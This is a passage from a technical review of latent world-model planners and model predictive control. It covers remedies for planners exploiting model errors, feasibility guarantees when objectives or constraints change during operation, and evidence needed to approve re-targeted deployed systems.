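The world models in this study predict one latent state for every five actions, so *g* can't recover each action. The moves +1, 0 and the moves 0, +1 both take the cart from 0 to 1, and the two end states don't reveal which came first. The check therefore compares only the sum *s*(*a*ₜ) of each block of actions. Over a plan of *H* blocks, the average mismatch is

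$$r(a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\rVert^2,$$

and the planner minimises

$$\hat c(a)+\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{sd}(\hat c)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}\,r(a),$$

where *ĉ* is the predicted cost. The ratio of standard deviations, taken over the current candidates, puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to penalise bad plans enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference for them.

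| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, reaching with an arm | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, moving a cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, moving a cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
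| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, pushing a block | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, pushing a block | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, pushing a block | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, point maze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped all seven planners that lost many problems. Five of the other six did worse with it, though some of these differences are small. The check adds at most about 3% to planning time in the cases Tian and colleagues timed, but engineers should first find out whether the planner needs it.

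Replanning hides much of the problem, because a controller can often recover from a bad first plan if that plan hasn't already broken something. On Wall, with the benchmark's usual replanning and each search stopped after ten iterations, CEM succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On the cube task, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

The check misses some errors. If an unrecorded wall blocks the cart's way to the left, the command −1 matches the predicted movement of −1, but the cart doesn't move. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness. A world model receives the action as an input, so its prediction can reveal the action without showing the right effect. With some of the paper's world models, a network could recover actions very accurately from predicted transitions but failed on real ones. Training *g* on real transitions, as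 Tian and colleagues do, reduces this risk but probably doesn't remove it.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Another remedy is to train several models and penalize plans for which their predictions differ. Lu and colleagues convert each model's predicted costs to a common scale, then add the standard deviation across models to the average. Suppose three models give plan P converted costs of −1.0, −1.1 and −0.9, and plan Q −3.0, −0.5 and −0.4. Q has the lower average cost, −1.3 against −1.0. Adding the standard deviation raises P to −0.92 and Q to −0.10, so the planner chooses P.

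On block pushing with LeWorldModel, this raised success from 89.6% with one model to 92.0% with three. One model given three times as many samples reached 89.3%, so the gain didn't come from extra computation alone. The method improved on single models in six of nine preregistered comparisons. However, it makes planning slower. With DINO-WM on Wall, one planning call took 74 seconds instead of 24.

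Averaging *M* models divides the independent part of their errors by √*M* but does not reduce the shared part. Models trained on the same data share many of their errors. Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors on the Wall task and reached 61%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. The five predictors had presumably all learned from the same faulty positions.

Re-targeting can lead a controller into unfamiliar situations, where disagreement may no longer reveal the model's errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that disagreement tracked errors well in a released robotic world model, even among predictions the same number of steps ahead. As its title suggests, though, disagreement can rank predictions correctly without giving the size of their errors. Vakalis found that disagreement ranked errors well near the training data but deteriorated away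 from it, where a warning would be most useful. In a navigation test in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), an ensemble predicted more accurately than a comparable single model but planned worse.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trained policies for a legged robot inside a world model. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward but lowered the imagined reward. Some penalties also become unreliable when the objective changes. *Dream-MPC* (2026), for example, measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several value functions learned for the original objective.

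### Staying near the data

Engineers can also restrict the planner to behaviour covered by the model's training data. The simplest way is to limit every action to the range in that data, although actions within the range can still form a sequence unlike any in the data. This limit raised CEM's success rate on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it from 64% to 61% for the cube and from 77% to 70% in the two rooms.

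*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives a block-pushing example in which CEM found a plan with a lower latent cost than an expert's, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest. The paper's planner, LEAP, starts from a plan proposed by a network trained on demonstrations and limits the final actions to an allowed range. It also decodes the predicted latent state into quantities such as positions and compares them with the goal, so a plan must match the goal in both the latent state and these quantities. Average success on four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. But a user who sets a new goal must supply those quantities as well as a picture, and the proposal network helps only if the demonstrations contain something similar.

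Jia and colleagues tested an extreme version that doesn't use the world model. They found the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end best matched the current situation and the goal, and executed their average. On 168 new tasks from Meta-World, the average solved 127. Using the model to choose one of the same 30 sequences instead solved at most 87. But averaging solved only 3 of 64 problems on Wall, because the recorded paths pass through the door at different times. Averaging also needs many demonstrations and the robot's own position at the goal. Without that position, it solved 13 of the 168 tasks.

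### Training on perturbed examples

Engineers can also make the model harder to exploit before anyone sets a new objective. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues take recorded transitions and change the latent state and the action slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error. They then train the model to predict the recorded outcome despite the change:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\lVert f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2\Big].$$

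θ stands for the model's weights, and fixed limits keep the changes δ small. This makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, so a gradient-based planner has fewer false minima to get stuck in.

With replanning, the gradient-based planner's success rose from 80% to 96% on Wall and from 68% to 98% in the point maze. CEM with the original model reached 82% and 92%, and took about ten times as long. Adding trajectories that the planner itself had produced, with outcomes corrected by the simulator, raised success in the maze to 88% but did not help on Wall or in block pushing, so more data from the places the planner visits is not always enough.

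The training formula doesn't include a goal, so engineers can do this once and then use the model for new goals. But the method can't teach the model about an obstacle that is missing from the data.

### Updating the model during use

A machine in operation observes the real result of every action. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to correct the world model between plans. After executing each block of actions, it compares the model's predictions with observations for the five most recent transitions, updates a few of the model's layers with one training step, and plans again. In the paper's timing tests, this added at most 0.03 seconds per decision.

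In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, success with CEM rose from 49.3% to 55.3%, or to 70.7% when the update adjusted an earlier layer of the predictor. When the object to be pushed had an unfamiliar shape, success nearly doubled. *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) tested the method on a wider range of changes, such as blurred images and heavier objects, and found a smaller average gain of 6.9 percentage points. The method lowered success in the two-room task.

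They point out that the model learns only from the actions the machine takes. If it wrongly predicts that the route through a door is blocked, the planner never chooses that route and the error is never corrected. Their own version also adjusts the weights to lower the predicted cost of the planner's candidates. This makes the machine try promising routes, and the results then correct the model. The average gain was 13.5 points, though this version also did worse than the unmodified model in the two rooms. The method deliberately makes the model overrate plans, which is reasonable in a simulator but dangerous where one wrong attempt can hurt someone.

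Both methods change the learned weights, so they go beyond re-targeting as defined here. Error margins, thresholds for unsafe states and test results all describe the model before its first update and may not apply afterwards. If the update changes the encoder, a classifier that takes the latent state as input receives different numbers for the same scene. AdaJEPA restores the original weights at the start of each episode, which prevents changes from accumulating across episodes, but the margins, thresholds and test results may still not apply after an update within an episode.

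### Finding out why a planner failed

More search, a better model and a better cost function solve different problems. Jia and colleagues distinguish search problems from scoring problems by computing the planner's predicted cost for a solution known to work. If that solution scores better than every plan the planner tried, the search missed it. If a failing plan scores as well or better, the scoring is at fault, because the planner would have rejected the known solution even if the search had found it.

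Scoring can fail because the cost formula is flawed or because the predictions are wrong. To find out which, an engineer can execute the plans and apply the same formula to the real outcomes. On Meta-World, Jia and colleagues found that the cost separated successes from failures very well on real outcomes (AUROC 0.94) but poorly on predicted outcomes (0.54), so the problem was in the predictions rather than the formula.

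| Result | Likely cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The known solution scores better than every plan tried | Search | More samples, or a better starting plan |
| A failing plan scores as well or better, but the formula ranks real outcomes correctly | Predictions | A better model, the round-trip check, or staying near the data |
| The formula ranks real outcomes wrongly | Cost function | Rewriting the cost |

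With DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures in block pushing came from the search, whereas all 67 on Meta-World came from the scoring. Drawing four times as many samples raised successes in block pushing from 62 to 70 out of 96, but on Meta-World they fell slightly, from 45 to 43 out of 112. The tests used short tasks with goals within the planner's horizon, because a planner whose horizon ends before the goal fails for other reasons.

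The diagnosis of a failed plan depends on which solution it is compared with. Jia and colleagues attributed most failures on Wall to the search, because a scripted route through the door scored better than CEM's candidates. Tian and colleagues found that failing plans on Wall scored better than CEM's earlier successful plans. Both findings can be true, because a failing plan may score better than a clumsy successful plan but worse than an efficient route.

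### A test for a new objective

For a new objective, the most informative test is the one that Tian and colleagues used, with a few additions.

1. Choose about 50 combinations of start and goal that the new objective is likely to produce, including some close to known hazards. Set aside a second group for the final check.
2. Run the planner with its normal settings and save its plan after every iteration.
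3. Execute each saved plan from the same start, in a simulator or somewhere it can do no harm. With 30 iterations, this takes 1,500 runs. On a physical machine, a few iterations per problem may have to do.
4. For each run, record the predicted cost, the cost of the real outcome under the same formula, whether the task succeeded and whether the machine broke a constraint.
5. Count the problems that some iteration solved and the final plan failed.
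6. If the planner loses many problems, stop the search at the iteration with the best real results, or add a remedy such as the round-trip check. Then repeat the test on the second group.
7. If no iteration solves a problem, script a solution or have a person demonstrate one, and use it to find the cause.

Recording success separately from cost matters because a plan can have a lower cost and still fail. In an example from *pico-WAM* (2026), two models each chose a plan from the same 256 candidates. Neither plan moved the block, but one had a lower real cost because the pusher ended nearer to it.

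In Tian and colleagues' tests on separate problems, planners that needed a remedy lost more than 10% of solved problems, and the others lost less than 8%. Fifty problems are too few to distinguish rates this close. If a planner solves 40 of the 50 and loses 4 of those 40, the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%, so a planner with a borderline result needs to be tested on more problems.

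Stopping early requires no extra computation, but it recovers only part of the loss. On Wall, it gave 56%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. The best stopping point also depends on the task, so a limit chosen for one objective may be wrong for another. Engineers should repeat the test after a substantial change to the objective, the planner's settings or the model's weights, even if the law doesn't require it.

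The test can only reveal errors that the simulator doesn't share. If engineers had built a simulator for Wall from the faulty stored positions, the bad plans would have succeeded in it. Correcting the positions on Wall worked at least as well as any change to the planner, so a large gap between predicted and real cost is also a reason to inspect the training data.

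## Changing the objective while the system is running

A new objective can pass every test with the machine starting at rest and still fail when someone switches to it during operation. By then the machine is moving at a speed that suited the old objective, and it may have no acceptable plan from that state. Control theorists can prove, under certain conditions, that a planner never runs out of acceptable plans and that the machine settles at its goal. Both proofs rely on comparing each plan with the one before it, so they assume the objective has not changed in between.

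### The two standard proofs

*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) sets out the usual conditions. The designer chooses a final region *S* around the goal, and every plan must end in *S*. From every state in *S*, some allowed action must keep the machine in *S*. For a vehicle, *S* could be standing still at the destination, and the action would be to keep the brakes on.

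Suppose the planner has found such a plan, with actions *a*₀ to *a*_{H−1} and predicted states *x*₀ to *x*_H.

1. The machine executes *a*₀ and arrives at *x*₁, as predicted.
2. The rest of the plan met the constraints a moment ago, so it still does.
3. The plan ends at *x*_H, inside *S*, so some allowed action *a*_H keeps the machine in *S*.
4. The actions *a*₁ to *a*_H therefore form an acceptable plan for the next step, and the argument repeats from there.

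The planner can always use this *shifted plan*, which drops the first action and appends a safe one, if it finds nothing better. This guarantee is called recursive feasibility. The cart with momentum lacked it because its plans didn't have to end in such a region.

The proof that the machine settles at its goal uses the same shifted plan. Let *J*ₜ be the total cost of the best plan at step *t*, and let the cost *c* of a single step be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The designer also chooses the terminal value *V* so that, inside *S*, it falls at each step by at least the cost of that step. The shifted plan leaves out the step just executed and adds one at the end, so its cost is

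$$J_t - c(x_0,a_0) + \big[\,c(x_H,a_H)+V(x_{H+1})-V(x_H)\,\big] \;\le\; J_t - c(x_0,a_0).$$

The best plan at the next step costs no more than the shifted plan, so the optimal cost falls by at least *c*(*x*₀, *a*₀) at every step until the machine reaches its goal.

### What each kind of change breaks

| Change between two steps | Is there still an acceptable plan? | Does the cost still fall? |
|---|---|---|
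| New constraint | Line 2 fails: the rest of the old plan may now be forbidden | There may be no shifted plan to compare with |
| New setpoint | Line 3 fails: the old plan ends in the region around the old setpoint | The two costs measure distances to different points |
| New cost weights | Yes, if *S* stays the same | The old and new costs of the same steps no longer cancel, and *V* may be out of date |

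A single jump in cost does little harm. When the cart is at 1 and its goal is at 2, its best plan costs 0. If the goal changes to −1, the best plan costs 1, and the cost then falls as before. A change that rules out every acceptable plan is more serious, because the planner then has no permitted action to return.

### A limit that arrives too late

A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. The road ahead is clear, and every plan so far has been safe. Then an operator forbids the vehicle from crossing a line 8 m ahead. No plan can satisfy this limit. Even with immediate full braking, the vehicle crosses the line at about 4.5 m/s and stops 2 m beyond it.

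The vehicle could have accepted the same limit when the line was still 10 m away, which was 0.2 seconds earlier. This assumes that braking starts at once. If the planner runs every 0.1 seconds, a new limit may wait that long before it has any effect, and the vehicle covers another metre. In general, a vehicle with speed *v*, braking *b* and delay *τ* can accept a limit at distance *d* only if

$$d \;\ge\; v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

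With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the line has to be at least 11 m away, so the operator acted 0.3 seconds too late. A diffusion planner that takes one second per decision would need 20 m.

*Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues, 2020) works out what a controller needs if constraints may appear at any time. The controller has to plan for the worst case of any constraint not yet known, so that later information can only loosen the constraints. A car, for example, must allow for every place a visible pedestrian could reach, and for someone stepping out from behind each obstacle or appearing at the edge of sensor range. Line 2 of the proof then holds again, because the old plan already allowed for whatever has appeared.

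Every plan must also lead to a state that is safe whatever happens, such as a robot arm that has stopped or a car parked in an emergency lane. Batkovic and colleagues assume that the parked car is safe. A pedestrian can still walk into it, but the car would not be responsible.

The same reasoning applies to limits set by an operator. If the vehicle must be able to obey any limit set at least 8 m ahead, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, it can never drive faster than about 8.5 m/s. This lowers its top speed by 15% at all times, even if the operator never sets a limit.

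### Setpoint tracking with an artificial goal

New setpoints are easier to handle, but they can still make planning fail. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two state variables that behave roughly like position and speed, and a horizon of three steps. From the state (0.6, 2.3), the planner could reach its setpoint at (4.9, 0.245). When the setpoint changed to (−4.9, 0.2), the planner had no acceptable plan, because the system could not turn round and get there in three steps.

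Their solution lets the optimiser choose an *artificial* steady state *x̄*, together with the action *ā* that holds the machine there. The plan has to end at *x̄* instead of the user's setpoint *g*:

$$\min_{a,\;\bar x,\;\bar a}\;\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(x_k-\bar x,\;a_k-\bar a)\;+\;O(\bar x,g)$$

subject to

$$x_0=s,\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,a_k),\quad h(x_k,a_k)\ge 0,\quad \bar x=f(\bar x,\bar a),\quad x_H=\bar x.$$

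The pair *x̄* and *ā* must also satisfy the constraints with a small margin. The offset cost *O* grows with the distance between the artificial goal and the real one. The setpoint *g* appears in *O* but not in the constraints, so changing it cannot make an acceptable plan unacceptable. The planner can always drop the plan's first action, append *ā* and keep the same *x̄*.

While *g* and *x̄* stay fixed, *O* cancels when costs are compared, so the earlier proof shows that the machine approaches *x̄*. Once the machine is close, shifting the artificial goal *x̄* a small distance *d* towards the real goal *g* adds a tracking cost proportional to *d*² but reduces *O* by an amount roughly proportional to *d*. For a small enough *d*, the reduction is larger, so the artificial goal moves towards the real one.

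Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when it receives a new destination 5 m ahead, and it plans over three seconds. The nearest point where it can be at rest after three seconds is 8.75 m ahead, so a planner that must end at the destination finds no feasible plan. With an artificial goal, the vehicle plans to stop further on, overshoots the destination and reverses back to it.

This works for new setpoints but not for new constraints, because the vehicle may overshoot a destination and come back, but it may not cross a limit even briefly. In the optimisation, a new limit changes *h*, and with the limit 8 m ahead there is still no acceptable plan.

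If the user asks for an unreachable setpoint, the machine settles at the reachable steady state with the lowest offset cost. A vehicle sent to position 30 with a limit at 15 would stop just short of 15. The software should report that it has substituted a different target, because an operator may otherwise mistake the stop for a fault or a completed task.

Excluding setpoints at the very edge of the constraints keeps the system from getting stuck at one when the goal changes. Limon and colleagues describe a system whose state doubles at each step, after which the controller can add or subtract at most 1. At state 1, the controller must subtract 1 at every step to hold the state there, and it can never lower it. If someone set a goal of 1 and the system reached it, later goals below 1 would have no effect.

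Köhler and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear systems. An acceptable plan exists at every step however often the target changes, but the system settles only if the target stops changing. To converge to the best reachable point, the system also needs a set of reachable outputs without gaps or dents. If a pillar stands between the artificial goal and the real one, every small shift of the artificial goal may make things worse, and the machine stops behind the pillar. The designer also needs a suitable final region for every possible setpoint. For a car model with five state variables, a 14-minute calculation done in advance produced these regions for a family of trajectories, including an evasive manoeuvre that nobody had planned.

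### Moving the reference gradually

An engineer who can't rewrite the optimisation can put a *reference governor* in front of the controller. This component passes on a modified setpoint whenever the requested one would lead to a violation. In *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024), the rule is

$$v_n = v_{n-1} + \eta\,(r_n - v_{n-1}),$$

where *r*ₙ is the requested reference, *v*ₙ the one applied, and η the largest fraction between 0 and 1 for which the predicted behaviour obeys the constraints. If the reference should move from 0 to 10 and the largest acceptable fraction is 0.3, the governor applies 3 and tries again at the next step. Setting η to zero keeps the old reference, which remains acceptable as long as the model and the constraints stay the same.

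*Feasibility Governor for Linear Model Predictive Control* (Nicotra, 2021) applies the idea to MPC with a governor that moves the reference only as far as the planner can still reach the new final region within its horizon. A slower planning program can also supply the references. In Köhler and colleagues' scheme, each new final region must contain the one the old plan was heading for, so the old plan remains acceptable.

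If a reference trajectory keeps advancing while an obstacle holds up the robot, the robot will rush to catch up once the way is clear. To prevent this, Batkovic and colleagues let the planner slow the clock that drives the reference, with a small penalty for doing so. The reference then stays near the delayed robot and later returns to its normal pace.

### Switching back and forth between costs

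Engineers already change cost weights during operation. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) describes a line of work that adapts the weights online without changing the model or constraints. If the final region is also fixed, changing the weights can't eliminate the last acceptable plan. But if the weights change too often, the machine may never settle, even though it would settle under each set of weights alone.

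Suppose a machine has two errors, *p* and *q*, and two possible actions. The first action turns the errors (*p*, *q*) into (2*q*, 0), and the second turns them into (0, 2*p*). Each step costs *p*² + *q*², multiplied by ten under cost A if the machine uses the second action, and under cost B if it uses the first. The planner always uses the first action under A and the second under B. In both cases, both errors are zero after at most two steps.

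Now let an operator switch between A and B after every step.

| Step | Cost in use | Errors before → after | Remaining cost before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0, 1) → (2, 0) | 5 → 4 |
| 2 | B | (2, 0) → (0, 4) | 20 → 16 |
| 3 | A | (0, 4) → (8, 0) | 80 → 64 |
| 4 | B | (8, 0) → (0, 16) | 320 → 256 |

The cost falls in every step, exactly as the proof requires. But each switch multiplies it by five, and the error doubles every time.

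The remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum time between switches. If the remaining cost shrinks to at most a fraction ρ of its value in each step and grows by at most a factor of μ at each switch, then *n* steps between switches are enough when μρⁿ is below 1. Here ρ = 0.8 and μ = 5, so the formula gives eight steps. Two are enough in this case, because the errors are already zero by then, so the formula can be very cautious. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) calculates bounds of this kind, using a separate function for each mode in place of the remaining cost.

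A looser rule limits only the *average* rate of switching. It allows a limited number of quick switches, after which they have to be spaced out (*Stabilizing switching signals*, 2017). *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a waiting time that is long enough as a strict minimum is too short as an average. A strict minimum is therefore the safer choice for a control panel.

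The driving controller in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (2024) picks new weights from a catalogue at fixed intervals. Each set of weights is safe when the car uses it alone, but as the example shows, a sequence of them may not be safe, so the length of the interval is worth testing separately.

Zhao, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems*, cover the harder case in which the dynamics, cost and constraints all change without notice. They calculate a *switching feasible set*, the states from which the planner can find an acceptable plan whichever mode comes next. After each switch the planner gets a longer horizon, which then shrinks step by step. With a longest horizon of five steps and a shortest of two, the machine must be inside the set by the third step and stay there until the next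 switch. The method can handle new constraints only if the designers knew them in advance. It also requires linear dynamics and a known dwell time for each mode.

### Learned models

With a learned model, line 1 of the feasibility proof fails because the machine does not arrive exactly at the predicted state. Suppose the model has learned a braking rate of 5 m/s² on dry roads, but the road is now wet and the true rate is 4 m/s². The vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop instead of the predicted 10 m. Even with no delay, the planner would accept a limit 11 m ahead, and the vehicle would stop 1.5 m beyond it.

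The guarantees can hold when errors are small. Köhler and colleagues report that a planner with a well-designed final region tolerates a sufficiently small mismatch, provided that penalties replace the hard limits on the state. A plan that must end at one exact point, as in the formulation above, is less robust. For larger errors, engineers tighten the constraints by a bound on the error, but they rarely know this bound for a neural network. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a planner that also learns the bound. This planner is guaranteed to find a plan without relaxing the constraints only if the actual error falls within the learned bound.

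Updating the model during operation also changes the planning problem between steps. The proof in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) requires that the set of models the controller considers possible never grows. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) similarly requires that the region its calibrated margins allow for a given future moment never shrinks as that moment approaches, though it may expand. *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information* (Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden, 2018) shows that predicted disturbances which change from step to step also break the standard guarantees, and recovers them by limiting the size of the change. Gradient updates to a neural network, like those of AdaJEPA, have no such limit.

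In *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, Oveissi and Goel (2026) use a controller that fits a linear model while it runs and a governor that checks references against the latest version of that model. After an update, the old reference may no longer pass, so keeping it by setting η to zero is not a safe default. The usual governor then gets stuck, because it can only choose references between the old one and the requested one. Oveissi and Goel search a wider range, and if no reference passes, they apply the one with the smallest predicted violation. This method worked in simulation on three systems, the largest with 100 state variables, but they prove no guarantee.

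Data alone can give a full guarantee for a narrow class of systems. *Data-Driven Tracking MPC for Changing Setpoints* (Berberich, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) replaces the model with one recorded trajectory and proves that the planner stays feasible through any change of setpoint. The system must be linear, and the recording must be noise-free and sufficiently varied. A robot that plans from camera images is not certain to meet any of these conditions. Most of the latent planners in the earlier sections also have no final region, so the standard proof would not cover them even with a perfect model and a fixed goal.

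Two parts of the theory still help in practice. The first is the shifted plan, which takes little compute to produce. Both proofs hold for any acceptable plan whose cost is no higher than the shifted plan's, even if it isn't the best plan. A sampling planner such as CEM or MPPI should therefore include the shifted plan among its candidates, so that it remains available even when the samples are poor. PlaNet lacks this protection because it discards its old plan at every step. The second is the requirement that a plan end in a state where the machine can remain. Engineers can impose this on a learned planner as a check, even without a proof that plans will always pass it.

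### A switching procedure

1. Predict where the machine will be when the change takes effect, including the time needed to check it. The new plan has to start from there.
2. Search for a plan that satisfies the new constraints, with margins for model error, and ends at a standstill or in another state where the machine can safely remain. Include the shifted old plan and a plan for immediate stopping among the candidates.
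3. If the search finds one, switch at the next planning step. Until then, the old objective stays in force.
4. If it finds none and the request is a preference, such as a new destination or a stricter speed limit for comfort, keep the old objective and tell the operator what would be acceptable. In the braking example, the nearest acceptable line is 11 m ahead.
5. If it finds none and the constraint describes a real hazard, refusing it protects nobody. Execute the plan with the least serious violation. The vehicle brakes fully and crosses the line at 4.5 m/s instead of 10.
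6. Move setpoints through an artificial goal or a governor, not in one jump.
7. Enforce a minimum time between changes of cost. A command to stop takes effect at once, but the waiting time applies before the machine may resume.
8. At every step, compute and store a new stopping plan from the current state, and execute it if a later search fails.

The old objective is a dependable fallback only until the switch, because the system may then move into a state that violates the old constraints. Suppose an operator raises a speed limit from 5 to 10 m/s and changes it back once the vehicle has reached 10. The vehicle needs a second of braking to comply, so no plan can satisfy the old limit from the first step.

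## Approving and re-testing a change on a deployed system

Even with a sound switching procedure, someone has to decide which objectives operators may give a deployed machine and what evidence they need first. Some of the best-documented cases come from buildings, because engineers have used planners with learned models there for years and can measure the savings.

### What deployed systems have gained

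*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that cooled a server floor in a large Google data centre. Every 30 seconds it set the fan speed and water valve of several dozen cooling units. It used a linear model learned from three hours of randomly varying the controls within a safe range. Its cost function added the squared deviations from target temperatures and pressures to the squared fan and water use. Engineers could change the targets, the weights on the cost terms, the range of each fan and valve, and how far each could move in one step.

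They ran this planner with two objectives. In one test it had the same target as the older controllers, which kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees above the temperature of the incoming water. In the other it directly controlled the temperature of the air in front of the servers, which the older controllers avoided because that temperature responds slowly and depends on several units at once. Running costs were 94% of the older controllers' with the old target and 90.7% with the new one, so changing the objective saved about three percentage points more. Each test lasted only about a day, and water temperature and server load varied. The model also kept updating itself, so this was not re-targeting in the strict sense.

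*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports a 17.9% cost reduction. That figure matches the fall in the planner's cost function, from 142.2 to 116.7, in the comparison where the bill fell by only 6%. People who approve a change should ask for its effect measured in money, energy or accidents.

A more recent controller lets residents decide how strictly it keeps to their temperature limits. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, measure violations in kelvin-hours, the number of degrees outside the limits multiplied by the time spent there. The user sets a budget α for the average violation per step. After each step, the controller updates a balance,

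$$\eta_t = \eta_{t-1} + K(\alpha - v_t),$$

where *v*ₜ is the latest violation and *K* sets how fast the controller reacts. A positive balance lets it relax the limits and save energy, up to a fixed maximum. After overspending, it tightens them again.

In three six-day tests in an occupied home, average violations stayed close to or below the budget. In a simulated building, the controller at one budget setting used 31.9% less energy than the building's default controller, with 36.2% less violation. Shi and Jones also cite a related controller that cut energy use by 20.5% in a real campus building while allowing violations 5% of the time.

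*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two controllers, each run for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Model predictive control (MPC), with cost weights tuned by an engineer, saved 18.1% of heat-pump energy compared with a constant thermostat setting. A controller that learned its own reward function saved 20.9%, but the residents reported discomfort three times. The uncertainty was large (4.4% to 30.9% for MPC), so the results do not show which controller saved more energy. These savings came from replacing a simpler controller, and only the Google test measured the effect of changing the objective in a working building.

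An authority can also restrict a whole fleet in service. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a ban on freeway driving to Waymo's permit for driverless cars, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three cars had entered an active construction closure, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Waymo voluntarily paused freeway driving in its other markets too, and kept driving on city streets. The DMV imposed the restriction on evidence of danger and will lift it only when Waymo shows that its corrections work, which is a sensible rule for other machines too.

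### Why old tests may not cover a new objective

A test under one objective examines the states and actions that objective leads to. *Very Exciting* (2026), a study of planning controllers for buildings, shows how much this can matter. A network trained on records of ordinary operation predicted temperatures with an average error of 0.08 K on similar records, but its error was 1.07 K larger on data from buildings under MPC. For another network, trained on data in which the controls had been deliberately ramped, the errors on the two tests differed by only 0.016 K. The networks also had different designs, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

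Lazic and colleagues ran into the same problem in the data centre. They trained a second model on a week of records from the older controllers, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration. With this model, the planner kept less closely to its targets and cost more to run. The older controllers had held conditions so steady that the records contained little information about what would happen if those conditions changed.

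A reviewer can estimate how much of the old evidence still applies. Let *f*(*x*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* in state *x* causes a failure such as a collision. If the machine and its surroundings stay the same, so does *f*. Let *d*_old and *d*_new be the shares of time that the machine spends on each combination of state and action under the two objectives. If no combination becomes more than *C* times as common, then

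$$p_{\text{new}} = \sum_{x,a} d_{\text{new}}(x,a)\,f(x,a) \;\le\; C\sum_{x,a} d_{\text{old}}(x,a)\,f(x,a) = C\,p_{\text{old}}.$$

If engineers check 3,000 independent moments of operation under the old objective and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If *C* is 10, the bound for the new objective is 1%, which may be too high. If the new objective leads to even one combination that never occurred before, *C* is infinite and the old tests give no bound.

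Tests of the brakes, sensors and emergency stop remain valid after the objective changes if the machine stays within the speeds, loads and temperatures they covered. A success rate measured on the old task does not apply to the new one. To determine whether earlier tests of the world model and its error margins still apply, engineers have to compare the states and actions in the new plans with those in the old tests, and rerun the planner test where they differ.

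### Approving a range of objectives in advance

Repeating all the tests for every new goal would remove most of the benefit of re-targeting. Engineers can instead define a family of objectives, test it once, and let operators choose any objective in it. For a heating system, the family might contain every target temperature from 19 to 23 °C, every energy weight between two limits, and an optional night mode. The software rejects any objective outside the family until someone has tested it.

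Testing only the ends of a range is not enough. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, and its cost is *w* times the travel time plus the energy used.

| Route | Time | Energy | Cost at *w* = 0.2 | Cost at *w* = 1 | Cost at *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, along the canal | 10 | 2 | **4** | 12 | 32 |
| B, over a narrow bridge | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | **10** | 22 |
| C, along the main road | 4 | 8 | 8.8 | 12 | **20** |

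Tests at *w* = 0.2 and *w* = 3 cover the canal and the main road. For any weight between 0.5 and 2, the robot takes the bridge, which nobody has tested.

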